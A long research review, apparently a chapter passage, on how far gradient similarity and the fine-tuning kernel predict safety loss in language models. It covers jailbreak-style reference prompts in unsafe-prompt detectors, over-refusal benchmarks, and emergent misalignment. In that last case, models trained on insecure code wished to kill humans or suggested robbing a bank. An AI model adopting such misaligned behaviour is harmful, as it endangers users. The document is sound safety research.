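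Fine-tuning and the kernel method could reach similar accuracy in different ways, so Malladi and colleagues checked two further conditions for fine-tuning to follow the kernel. To test whether outputs change linearly, they put the parameter change from a real fine-tuning run into the first-order formula $f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta_{\text{FT}}-\theta_0\rangle$ and measured the accuracy of this linearized model. To test whether features stay fixed, they recomputed the kernel after training and averaged the relative change in its entries.

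The table gives accuracies in percent for training with Adam on 64 examples per label. The kernel is the symmetric version built from the signs of the gradients.

| Task | Starting model | Kernel regression | Linearized run | Real fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 79.0 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 32.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 48.5 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 51.2 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 74.2 |
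| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 48.1 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 67.9 |
| The same, in a second data set (SNLI) | 49.8 | 64.1 | 56.9 | 76.9 |

The linearized run recovered 93% of real fine-tuning's improvement on two-grade reviews but only 26% on SNLI. On MNLI with 16 examples per label, real fine-tuning raised accuracy from 48.1% to 56.8%, while the linearized run lowered it to 43.6%.

Kernel regression consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of these also met the conditions for linearity and fixed features. A run counted as linear if the linearized model recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and features counted as fixed if their average relative change was below 2. Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

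Kernel regression solved the news-topic task, but the best Adam runs did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate that gave the best accuracy took the model out of the kernel regime, and that a very small one would have kept it there. Developers usually choose the learning rate for performance, so their models may leave the kernel regime without their noticing.

### Why prompts matter

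The kernel's close match to fine-tuning depended largely on the fill-in-the-blank format. With the prompt, plain gradient descent reached 89.7% accuracy on two-grade reviews and its kernel reached 89.2%. When Malladi and colleagues instead put a new classification layer on top of the model, which was then the usual method, the figures were 85.6% and 77.7%. Removing the words "It was" from the prompt and leaving only the blank hardly affected fine-tuning with 16 examples per label, but kernel accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.3%.

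Their explanation is that a good prompt turns the task into something the model can already nearly do, so errors are small, the parameters need to move only a little, and the gradient features change little. They prove a version of this for networks whose width goes to infinity, assuming that the starting error goes to zero as width grows. The evidence for that assumption is weak. From RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large, the average error fell on only four of nine tasks and rose on three, and the models also differ in depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

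The kernel's failures partly fit the explanation. The prompt for classifying questions was only a blank and a colon, and the kernel reached 77.8%, compared with 93.2% for fine-tuning. In MNLI and SNLI, the label word "Maybe" produced ungrammatical sentences. But the kernel did poorly on those two data sets even though the starting model was already well above chance on them. It could solve other sentence-pair tasks on which the model started near chance. Malladi and colleagues call this a deeper mystery.

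If the explanation is broadly right, the starting kernel is likely to predict the effects of safety training less accurately when the model starts with large errors. Teaching an assistant to ask before moving a father's savings is a small adjustment if it already asks fairly often, but training a model that refuses harmful requests to comply with them starts from very large errors.

### What a pass leaves open

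The average relative change can stay below 2 even if the effect of consent on similarity changes completely. In the earlier four-situation table, where topic added 0.7 to similarity and consent added 0.2, deleting the consent component would change the entries by an average of only 0.22. Doubling every entry would give an average change of 1 and leave the grouping unchanged. For the plain kernel on two-grade reviews, Malladi and colleagues measured changes of 0.39 with 16 examples per label and 0.66 with 64. These changes are more than large enough to include the loss of a minor feature, but they could also be mostly a harmless change of scale.

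The measurements also use test inputs from the same task as the training examples. Whether training on medical questions changes behavior on financial ones depends on kernel entries between different tasks. These entries may be small, so a slight change in the features could change them a lot in relative terms. The test therefore supports the kernel account for new examples of the trained task, which is where the account is least needed for predicting safety.

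### Forcing a model to stay linear

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* makes the kernel regime something a developer can choose, by adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on distance from the starting parameters. Under squared loss, and if the outputs vary smoothly with the parameters, the distance traveled by time $t$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

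Without the penalty, the factor is $t$, so it reaches 10 at time 10 and 100 at time 100. With $\lambda=0.1$, it is 6.3 at time 10 and levels off at 10. These are upper limits, so an unpenalized model may still stay close to its start.

The guarantee for the outputs is weaker, because the paper's bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearized version grows with training time even with the penalty. Too strong a penalty also hurts performance and can weaken the consent distinction, as in the earlier contrast-pair example.

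### How curvature can lead to safety loss

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the father's assistant on tax calculations, and only two parameters matter, $u$ and $v$, both starting at 0. The output on the tax example is $f=u+c\,uv$, and the assistant's caution about consent is $h=v$. The gradient feature of the tax example is $(1+cv,\;cu)$, and that of the consent request is $(0,1)$. Their kernel entry is the dot product $cu$, which is 0 at the start but grows as training increases $u$. If the kernel stayed at its starting value, tax training would never affect caution. With $c=0.2$ and a constant error of size 1 pushing $f$ up, $v$ instead drifts to about 0.1 at time 1 and 0.4 at time 2. If the harm is half the square of this drift, doubling the training time makes the harm about 16 times as large.

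*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* generalizes this mechanism. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $\nabla g$ its matrix of second derivatives. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3).$$

The paper studies the parameter directions in which a small step most changes the probabilities of safe responses. It assumes that these directions are few, that $g$ is almost perpendicular to them, and that $(\nabla g)\,g$ has a component of size at least $\gamma$ along them. Movement along them then grows with $t^2$. Safety loss grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with $t^4$.

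The proof applies only if the three conditions hold, and only for a short initial period. It also assumes that the starting model is optimal on the safety skill, though an appendix weakens this assumption. The lower bound on the movement is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t$, less higher-order terms, where $\varepsilon$ limits the initial overlap. The bound is therefore uninformative until $t$ exceeds roughly $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, and by then the approximation may no longer hold. The paper calls safety loss structurally inevitable under these conditions, but it did not measure $\gamma$ in a language model because the second-order calculation required too much computation.

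The paper's own experiments support the first condition by showing that gradients on 100 safe responses vary mostly along a few directions. The evidence that harmless tasks damage safety, and that the damage can appear suddenly, comes largely from other researchers' experiments. The overlap score described earlier doesn't test the curvature mechanism. It is calculated from the total parameter change after fine-tuning, so a high score could come from curvature or from overlap already present at the first step.

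Another problem with using this argument against the kernel account is that the loss can curve without gradient features moving. Two training examples can push caution in opposite directions and cancel at first. If the model fits one of them faster, they stop cancelling and caution drifts, even though every gradient feature is fixed. Kernel regression already predicts this drift. It can't account only for the kind of curvature in the tax example, where the features themselves change, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

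### Is safety loss unrelated to similarity?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* concludes from earlier experiments that safety loss is "task-dependent (not similarity based)". The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that fine-tuning updates do not point in random directions, which is the paper's baseline for comparison. In a model with 3 billion parameters and, say, 1,000 safety-sensitive directions, on average one three-millionth of a random update's squared length would lie along those directions. Fine-tuning damages safety far too often for its updates to be random in this sense. But the kernel account does not require random updates, since gradients on different inputs come from the same network and may share large components.

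The paper also cites findings that natural measures of similarity between data sets predict safety loss poorly. These findings are evidence against predicting it from similarity of text or task, which can differ from gradient similarity. One of the paper's main citations supports using gradient similarity, because He, Xia and Henderson found the damaging examples in harmless-looking data by comparing gradients.

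The overlap score is itself built from gradient similarities. Let $s_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of safe response $j$, and $\Delta\theta$ the parameter change from fine-tuning. Leaving aside the random compression used to save memory, the score is

$$\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\langle s_j,\Delta\theta\rangle^2.$$

After one step of plain gradient descent, the parameter change $\Delta\theta$ is minus the learning rate times the sum of the training examples' loss gradients. The score is then an average of squared sums of inner products between loss gradients. The score's success in full fine-tuning is therefore some evidence that gradient similarity matters for safety loss.

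One clear exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions, chosen by gradient matching, that the overlap score did not clearly mark as dangerous. Full fine-tuning on them raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, while 100 chosen at random raised it only to 1.76. The paper suggests that noise from the compression or the variety of the instructions may be responsible. Since gradient matching found these examples, the exception is stronger evidence against this particular score than against gradient similarity in general.

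### Gaining and losing alignment

If the kernel is stable enough, it should be possible to derive how fast a model gains or loses good behavior. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) attempt this in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Their alignment score is the probability that the model gives an acceptable response, averaged over prompts. They adopt Ren and Sutherland's assumption that the relative influence of examples on one another stays roughly stable. They then split the change in the score into a "driving force", which depends on the training targets, and a "rebound force", which depends on the model's current predictions.

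In the simplest case, changing the score of one token affects no other token. The rebound force on a choice of opening token is then

$$-\pi^{+}\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^{+})^2+\pi^{-}\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^{-})^2,$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of an acceptable and an unacceptable response, and $\tilde\pi^+$ and $\tilde\pi^-$ give the probabilities of each opening within the two kinds. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, and its unacceptable responses are spread evenly over ten openings. If every refusal starts with the same token, the rebound force is −0.89. If the refusals are spread evenly over four openings, it is −0.22. The formula thus predicts that varied refusals will be more durable.

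The rebound has no effect without training, so calling it a "force" can be misleading. The driving force and the rebound are two parts of the usual gap between prediction and target. If the training data matched the model's own predictions exactly, the driving force in the first case would be +0.89 and nothing would change.

Huang and colleagues trained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to be safe and then fine-tuned them on unsafe responses. Safety fell rapidly to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained on narrower sets of safe responses lost safety faster, even when compared at equal safety. This also happened when the second stage used ordinary instructions. In the theory, kernel entries between the ordinary instructions and the harmful requests multiply both forces, so the result suggests that either those entries were not negligible or the gradient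 features changed.

In a third stage, the models returned to their original training data. Models with longer first-stage training relearned it faster, even from checkpoints with about equal alignment scores. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a lasting change in how the models spread probability among responses, but a kernel that changed during the first stage could produce the same pattern. They did not measure the kernel, which they consider intractable at this scale. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full kernel has ten billion entries for each pair of token positions. Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as consistency evidence.

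### Adapters, Adam and longer training

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two much smaller matrices. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA roughly preserves the kernel of full fine-tuning when the rank is large enough and training uses plain gradient descent. $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero, so the adapter's initial gradient is a random projection of the full one, and random projections approximately preserve inner products. Malladi and colleagues regard the result as meaningful only when full fine-tuning would itself be in the kernel regime.

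The adapter's kernel can also move when the full gradients do not. If $G(x)$ is the gradient with respect to $W$, the entry for two inputs is

$$\langle B^{\top}G(x),B^{\top}G(x')\rangle+\langle G(x)A^{\top},G(x')A^{\top}\rangle.$$

The second term starts at zero and grows with $A$, adding weight to directions the adapter has already learned. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, training the Llama model on the 100 instructions raised its harmfulness to 3.70 with full fine-tuning but left it at 1.18 with LoRA. The overlap score also did not track harm clearly in the LoRA runs. The paper suggests that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights. Predictions from the full kernel may therefore fail for adapters, although the gap in harmfulness could also be partly because the two kinds of run moved the model by different amounts.

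Adam can change which inputs count as similar. Suppose the training example has gradient feature $(10,1,1,1)$, and two other inputs have $(10,-1,-1,-1)$ and $(-1,3,3,3)$. Their kernel entries with the training example are 97 and −1 under the plain kernel, but 7 and 8 under the sign-based kernel for early Adam. A feature such as consent could therefore gain influence under Adam if it has small effects on many parameters and the effects of topic are concentrated in a few. With one example per step, the sign-based formula also uses only the sign of the error, so a contrast example that the model already handles well would produce as large a step as one it gets badly wrong, although Adam's averaging over steps softens this. Malladi and colleagues cite Littwin and Yang's result that no kernel describes Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches.

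The number of epochs is a poor measure of how far fine-tuning departs from the kernel account. With two labels and 16 examples of each, Malladi and colleagues allowed 1,024 steps in batches of 2 to 8, which is 64 to 256 passes through the data. They kept the best checkpoint, so the chosen model may have come from earlier in the run. Many of these runs still looked linear, presumably because the model changes little once it fits a few examples. A single pass through a large and varied data set could change it much more.

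Long reinforcement learning adds a separate problem, because the model writes its own training responses. As its behavior changes, it produces new responses, and rewards determine how strongly each one counts. Even if the kernel stayed perfectly fixed, we could not use it alone to predict which responses the model will produce. Huang and colleagues cite evidence of linear structure in some reinforcement learning trajectories, but a model's gradient features can change even while its parameters move in a straight line.

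### Where the starting kernel is a good guide

Fine-tuning should follow the kernel account most closely when it is short and supervised, with a small learning rate and a task whose format the model already handles well. In that case, the starting kernel should give good predictions for similar inputs if it matches the optimizer. The direct evidence comes from a small model that classifies text. Extending this conclusion to an assistant's one-step choices, such as whether to go ahead or ask, is reasonable but less certain.

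For longer supervised runs, the starting kernel may still indicate which examples will have the most influence but give the wrong effect sizes. It deserves much less trust when training reverses established behavior, uses a high learning rate or is a long reinforcement learning run. The starting model can remain informative in some of these cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the starting model's internal activations on test prompts could predict detailed alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. But activations are not gradient features, so this result does not show that the kernel formula holds.

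A developer can check whether a finished run followed the kernel account without calculating the full kernel. For each output, they compare the actual change with the inner product of the output's gradient feature at the start of the run and the parameter change. For the father's assistant, the outputs are the log-odds of holding off on each financial request, with and without his consent. Log-odds are more useful here than accuracy, which could stay the same while the gap between the two requests closed.

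## Gradient similarity among harmful and harmless requests

The 2024 detector *GradSafe* provided the first clear measurement of how similar the gradients on harmful requests are to one another. It is designed to screen requests using only the gradients of an existing assistant, without training a classifier. It starts from Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained assistant with 7 billion parameters, and measures similarity as the cosine between loss gradients.

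### How the detector compares requests

*GradSafe* needs only four reference prompts. One unsafe prompt asks for fake news about China, and the other tries to persuade the model to ignore its rules and write pornography. The two safe prompts ask for cake instructions and a story about pets. The method pairs each prompt with the response "Sure", takes the loss gradient, and cuts the gradient of every weight matrix into rows and columns, which gives 2,498,560 slices.

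For each slice, the method averages the two unsafe gradients and computes the cosine between each reference prompt's gradient and that average. It keeps the slice if the unsafe prompts' mean cosine exceeds the safe prompts' by more than 1. Only 11.78% of row slices and 3.53% of column slices pass, about 200,000 in all. Each unsafe gradient is part of the average, so even two perpendicular unsafe gradients of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.71 with it. But no cosine exceeds 1, so a gap above 1 requires the safe prompts' mean cosine to be negative. A new request's score is the mean cosine between its gradient and the unsafe average over the selected slices.

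The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe requests that the detector flags, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A random score gets an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe requests in the test. The two tests were XSTest, a set of 450 short prompts, and ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. The table includes several variants the designers tried. Its AUPRC for a random score on ToxicChat is based on the counts in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026).

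| Gradient and response | Test | AUPRC | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected slices, "Sure" | XSTest | 0.936 | 0.44 |
| Selected slices, "I'm Sorry" | XSTest | 0.914 | 0.44 |
| Selected slices, "I" | XSTest | 0.687 | 0.44 |
| Selected slices, "Sure", pretrained model | XSTest | 0.574 | 0.44 |
| Selected slices, "Sure" | ToxicChat | 0.755 | 0.07 |
| Whole gradient, "Sure" | ToxicChat | 0.633 | 0.07 |

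Llama Guard, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses to detect unsafe content, scored 0.889 on XSTest and 0.635 on ToxicChat.

The selected slices are weak evidence about what ordinary fine-tuning would do, because the method chose them for separating the two classes, and ordinary fine-tuning changes all the parameters. The whole-gradient result is more relevant, and there the cosine separated unsafe from safe prompts about as well as Llama Guard did on ToxicChat. The designers did not report results for this variant on XSTest, so the separation might have depended on alarming words. They also trained a simple classifier on the slice cosines using ToxicChat's labels, which raised AUPRC from 0.755 to 0.816, but ordinary fine-tuning has no such labels.

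### Alarming words in harmless requests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 to find models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts, of ten types, that use words found in dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The other 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts. A detector that reacts to "kill" or "knife" would flag both safe and unsafe prompts.

When *GradSafe* asked Llama-2-7b-chat whether each prompt was safe, the model caught 99% of the unsafe prompts but also flagged about 190 of the 250 safe ones, a precision of 0.509. Scoring the same model's gradients caught 95% of the unsafe prompts and flagged only about 32 safe ones. This is good evidence that gradient similarity does not depend only on the words in a prompt. The four reference prompts also contain nothing about killing or weapons, so direct word overlap with them can hardly explain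 the result. But *GradSafe* did not test a word-overlap baseline, and many of the unsafe prompts state their harmful aim in a few telltale words.

A detector with a high AUPRC can still get the moral difference between two requests backwards. Chiniya and colleagues report that *GradSafe* flagged "How do I whittle a knife?" but missed a version in which the user wants the knife to kill their sister. On ToxicChat, it missed a request for help hiding a camera in a sister's room, which is wrong mostly because the sister hasn't consented, but flagged a question about how to ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. Chiniya and colleagues picked these examples to show where their own method succeeds and fails, however, and *GradSafe* missed only about ten of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts.

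"Unsafe" is also a much broader label than stakes, consent or power. It covers fake news, pornography and bomb-making, whose main similarity is that a developer wants the assistant to refuse them. A request to move a father's savings without his knowledge can look ordinary, and these tests give no evidence that its gradient would resemble that of a bomb-making request.

### Similar harms or similar refusals

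Even when the response is always "Sure", the loss gradient depends on the model's prediction error, and cosine similarity still reflects how that error is distributed across tokens. Suppose an assistant can open with "Sure", "I cannot" or "Here". It assigns these openings probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 after each of two harmful requests, and 0.30, 0.02 and 0.68 after a harmless one. With "Sure" as the target, the error (prediction minus target) is (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05) for each harmful request and (−0.70, 0.02, 0.68) for the harmless one.

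Now suppose that the gradient features of the three scores are perpendicular to one another, equally long, and the same for every request, so they contain no information about harm. The loss gradients of the two harmful requests still have a cosine of 1 with each other, but each has a cosine of only 0.56 with that of the harmless request. This difference comes entirely from the assistant's tendency to refuse, which it learned in safety training.

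The results in the table are consistent with this explanation. *GradSafe* reports that AUPRC fell to 0.574, not far above chance, when the purely pretrained version of Llama-2 replaced the chat model, and concludes that the method depends on safety training. "I'm Sorry" worked nearly as well as "Sure", while "I", which can begin either a refusal or an answer, worked much less well. The signal seems strongest when the response indicates whether the assistant will comply.

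This is weak evidence against the expectation that training on human text alone makes harmful requests similar in the kernel. A pretrained model has little reason to answer a request with "Sure", so the gradient of that word may have little to do with what the model has learned about right and wrong. A fairer test would use a response that expresses a moral judgment in ordinary prose, such as a sentence about whether the person affected would object.

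### Newer models and real conversations

Several later detectors keep the basic idea but change how they compare gradients. In *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) split the gradient by model component, such as an attention head, normalize each part, and take the absolute value of every entry. They then compare the result with both safe and unsafe references. Without selecting slices, this method reached an AUPRC of 0.955 on XSTest and 0.789 on ToxicChat with the same Llama-2 chat model. Six agreeing responses, from "Yes" to "Absolutely, I'm happy to help", all gave scores between 0.94 and 0.96.

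Predicting the effects of fine-tuning, however, requires the signs of the gradient entries. Taking absolute values makes the gradients (1, −1) and (−1, 1) identical, although a step that raises one output would lower the other. The method of Yang and colleagues therefore identifies which parameters a request is sensitive to, but reveals little about which behaviors would strengthen or weaken together. When they kept the signs, AUPRC dropped to 0.575, but their scoring formula makes this hard to interpret. It divides the similarity to the unsafe reference by the sum of the similarities to the unsafe and safe references. With an unsafe similarity of 0.3 and a safe similarity of −0.2, the score is 3. If the safe similarity falls to −0.4, the score becomes −3, even though the request is now less similar to the safe reference.

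Chiniya and colleagues flag a request only if its gradients for both "Sure" and "Sorry" resemble the unsafe references. On XSTest, their F1 score (which combines precision and recall, here out of 100) was 91 for Llama-3.2-3b and between 83 and 89 for three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Gradients can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts in models besides Llama-2. Model size may also matter, since in Qwen-2.5 models Yang and colleagues found little benefit over simply asking the model at up to 3 billion parameters, but clear gains at 7 and 14 billion.

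Results on conversations are less encouraging. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applied the original scoring rule to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It compared harmful conversations with 183 synthetic harmless chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, and with 2,000 real chats matched in length to the harmful ones. AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic chats and 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 9% of the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones. The synthetic chats were short, polished and on topic, so style and length probably explain part of the 0.98. The comparison somewhat overstates the decline, since some of the real chats contained text that looked like an attempt to get around the model's rules.

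On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same method reached an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.59 against real chats. The model's gradients can still carry a signal for harm, because Yang and colleagues' unsigned score worked on that model with short XSTest prompts. Sheta and colleagues conclude that a gradient detector must be recalibrated for each model. This matters for the kernel account because a similarity found in one model with tidy prompts may be absent in another model or in ordinary conversation.

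### Skill or surface form

Earlier work gave some reason to expect that gradient similarity reflects meaning as well as wording, especially in larger models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) traced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters back to their training text. In smaller models, the most influential passages tended to share wording with the output, while in larger ones they more often shared its theme. However, the influence scores included a Hessian correction and concerned pretraining text, so they don't directly measure how one fine-tuning example affects another.

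The year after, Xia, Malladi and colleagues made a stronger claim about fine-tuning data. Their method, LESS, ranks candidate examples by the cosine between their gradients and those of a few examples of a target task, then trains on the top 5%. They wrote that this signal "goes beyond surface form cues" and identifies the reasoning skills the task requires. But tasks and answer formats are usually correlated in such data. If every knowledge test is multiple choice, a method that selects examples because their answers are letters will appear to select them for the knowledge they test.

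In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied question content and answer format separately. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, arithmetic, science and computer code, and wrote each set in seven answer formats. Two formats were binary (true/false and yes/no), four offered a choice of four options, and one used JSON, a machine-readable format. For 64 examples in each of the 35 data sets, they computed the gradient of the loss on the correct answer. They left out the vocabulary tables so that shared answer words could not directly drive the result.

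Individual gradients are noisy, so Kim and colleagues corrected the average cosine $\hat c(A,B)$ between two data sets for the average cosines $c_A$ and $c_B$ within each:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}.$$

If examples within each set had an average cosine of 0.2, a corrected value of 0.4 would mean an average cosine of only 0.08 between examples from different sets. The corrected value was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format, but near zero for the same benchmark in different classes of format, about the same as for two unrelated data sets. The ordering was the same in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at every stage of training examined, from early pretraining to finished assistants.

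Under the kernel account, this could limit safety training considerably. A developer might train the father's assistant on yes-or-no questions about whether it may move money without asking him, but in use the assistant might move money by writing a JSON command. If these gradients behave like the ones Kim and colleagues measured, the training's average first-order effect on the commands would be close to zero.

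Their average could miss the kind of transfer that matters, however. Suppose half of the yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes" and half "no", and the two answers push the parameters in opposite directions along some consent-related component. The JSON examples might contain the same component, with the same opposite signs. Training on each example would then help with its counterpart in the other format, but the effects would cancel when averaged over all pairs. Averaging keeps only what the examples in a set have in common, which is likely to be the format. The study shows that format accounts for this shared part of the gradients. Content could still affect how the gradients differ between examples, and the earlier contrast-pair calculation found transfer in those differences.

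Kim and colleagues also examined the examples that LESS had selected. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the method chose examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool, but this raised them only from 0.9% of the pool to about 3% of the selection. Length shifted much more, with long answers making up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the selection. For BBH, a set of reasoning problems, the method favored step-by-step answers by a factor of 2.4, and for TydiQA, a reading test with brief answers, it favored short answers by a factor of 1.9. Kim and colleagues dispute the inference that similar gradients indicate a shared skill, though not that selected data can improve scores. Matching the test's format may be a legitimate reason for the improvement.

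### Gradients and word overlap

Shared vocabulary, like shared format, is a surface similarity. The usual baseline for it is BM25, a search-engine formula that scores two texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts and model responses, once with BM25 and once with influence scores. For OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the top 100 documents from BM25 and from plain gradient inner products overlapped by about 1%, compared with 0.1% for random rankings. Plain gradient similarity is therefore very different from a measure of shared words.

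With a Hessian correction, the overlap rose to 11%. The earlier argument was that such a correction could bring out consent, but Anders and colleagues' result suggests it may bring out rare shared words instead. They used general text and did not look for moral features.

Low overlap with BM25 could mean that gradients follow meaning, but it could equally come from noise. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, created a case where the right answer was known. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and asked about each fact in a format that the source documents did not use. BM25 found the sources reliably, while most gradient methods found fewer than 35% of them. When they added documents that imitated the question's format but described an irrelevant function, the recall of TRAK,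 one of the two best gradient methods, fell to almost zero.

Their explanation begins with the gap term. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the usual loss satisfies

$$\nabla_\theta\big(-\log p\big)=(1-p)\;\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

Once the model has learned a fact and predicts the key token with probability 0.99, that token's gradient is only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, while the gradient of a filler word with probability 0.5 is half of its log-odds gradient. Filler words therefore outweigh the token that contains the fact when gradients are summed over the document. In one setting, plain gradient inner products found 1% of the source documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

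So the gradients contained the relevant content, but a plain inner product did not recover it. Even when a feature can be recovered from gradients, it may not have much weight in real fine-tuning, which uses the usual loss and every token of the response. Part of the problem should be milder when a researcher predicts a run from the starting model, because that model has not yet learned the fact and still makes large errors on the key tokens. BM25's success is also specific to the task, because each invented function had a unique name. No particular word marks missing consent. The daughter might write "he doesn't need to know" about her father, or never mention him.

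*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples across seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gradient methods agreed little with methods based on shared words, and their rankings had almost no correlation with those from text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. This pattern was stable across models.

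They also read some of the nearest neighbors in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned separately on each of five data sets. Examples with similar gradients often had the same structure or the same kind of answer but few words in common. For instance, the neighbors of safety refusals sometimes included answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. The requests were unrelated, but in both cases the assistant gives a stock reply instead of performing a task. The reading was informal and covered only 60 comparisons, and methods based on embeddings and on the model's internal states produced similar groups. Still, the result is consistent with the calculation above, in which harmful requests became similar only because the assistant refused them. If refusals group in this way, training the father's assistant to decline transfers he has not approved could make it more likely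 to decline other requests, including ones he has approved, while doing little for cases where it should stop and ask him.

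## Gradient similarity before and after emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for the kernel account because the harmful behavior seems to share neither topic nor style with the training examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe the training set as 6,000 requests for Python code with replies that contain security flaws. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The function in the reply also lets every account on the computer change the copy, and the reply gives no warning.

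After training on such replies, models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user asked one model for a wish, it said it would like to be able to kill humans who were dangerous to it. Training on other kinds of bad examples has the same effect. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

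*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) summarizes two controls from the original experiment. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

The teaching control comes close to a contrast pair. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the two insecure sets have identical replies and differ only in their requests. The user in the control knows about the flaw and wants it, while the user in the original set receives it unknowingly. This resembles the difference between moving a father's savings with his agreement and moving them without his knowledge. Only the original set made models broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment.

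If the kernel account explains the spread, the loss gradients of the original insecure examples should already be more similar in the starting model to those of harmful answers to unrelated questions than either control's gradients are. Reddy and colleagues tested this for the secure-code control.

### How SimpleLoRIF compares examples

Storing full loss gradients for thousands of examples takes too much memory in a large model, so Reddy and colleagues compress them with a method called SimpleLoRIF. Within each linear layer $\ell$ of the network, the loss gradient is a matrix. It sums, over the tokens of the text, the products of the layer's inputs $X_\ell$ and the error signals $\delta Y_\ell$ at its outputs. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both by fixed random matrices,

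$$M_\ell=(\delta Y_\ell P_\ell^{\text{out}})^{\top}(X_\ell P_\ell^{\text{in}}),$$

which shrinks the gradient to 32 rows and 32 columns. It then approximates $M_\ell$ by a single product of two vectors, $u_\ell v_\ell^{\top}$, and stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

$$s(z,z')=\sum_\ell\,(u_\ell\cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell\cdot v'_\ell),$$

the inner product of their compressed loss gradients. To save time, the sum covers only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. The method has no Hessian correction.

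Reddy and colleagues applied it to two assistants, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and to versions of each that had become misaligned through training on the insecure code. They asked the misaligned versions questions unrelated to code, and another language model, Claude 5 Opus, selected the clearly misaligned answers. They then gave each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples an influence score, which is its average similarity to these answers. The AUC here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

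| Model that supplies the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Misaligned Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Misaligned Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | Misaligned Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Misaligned Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

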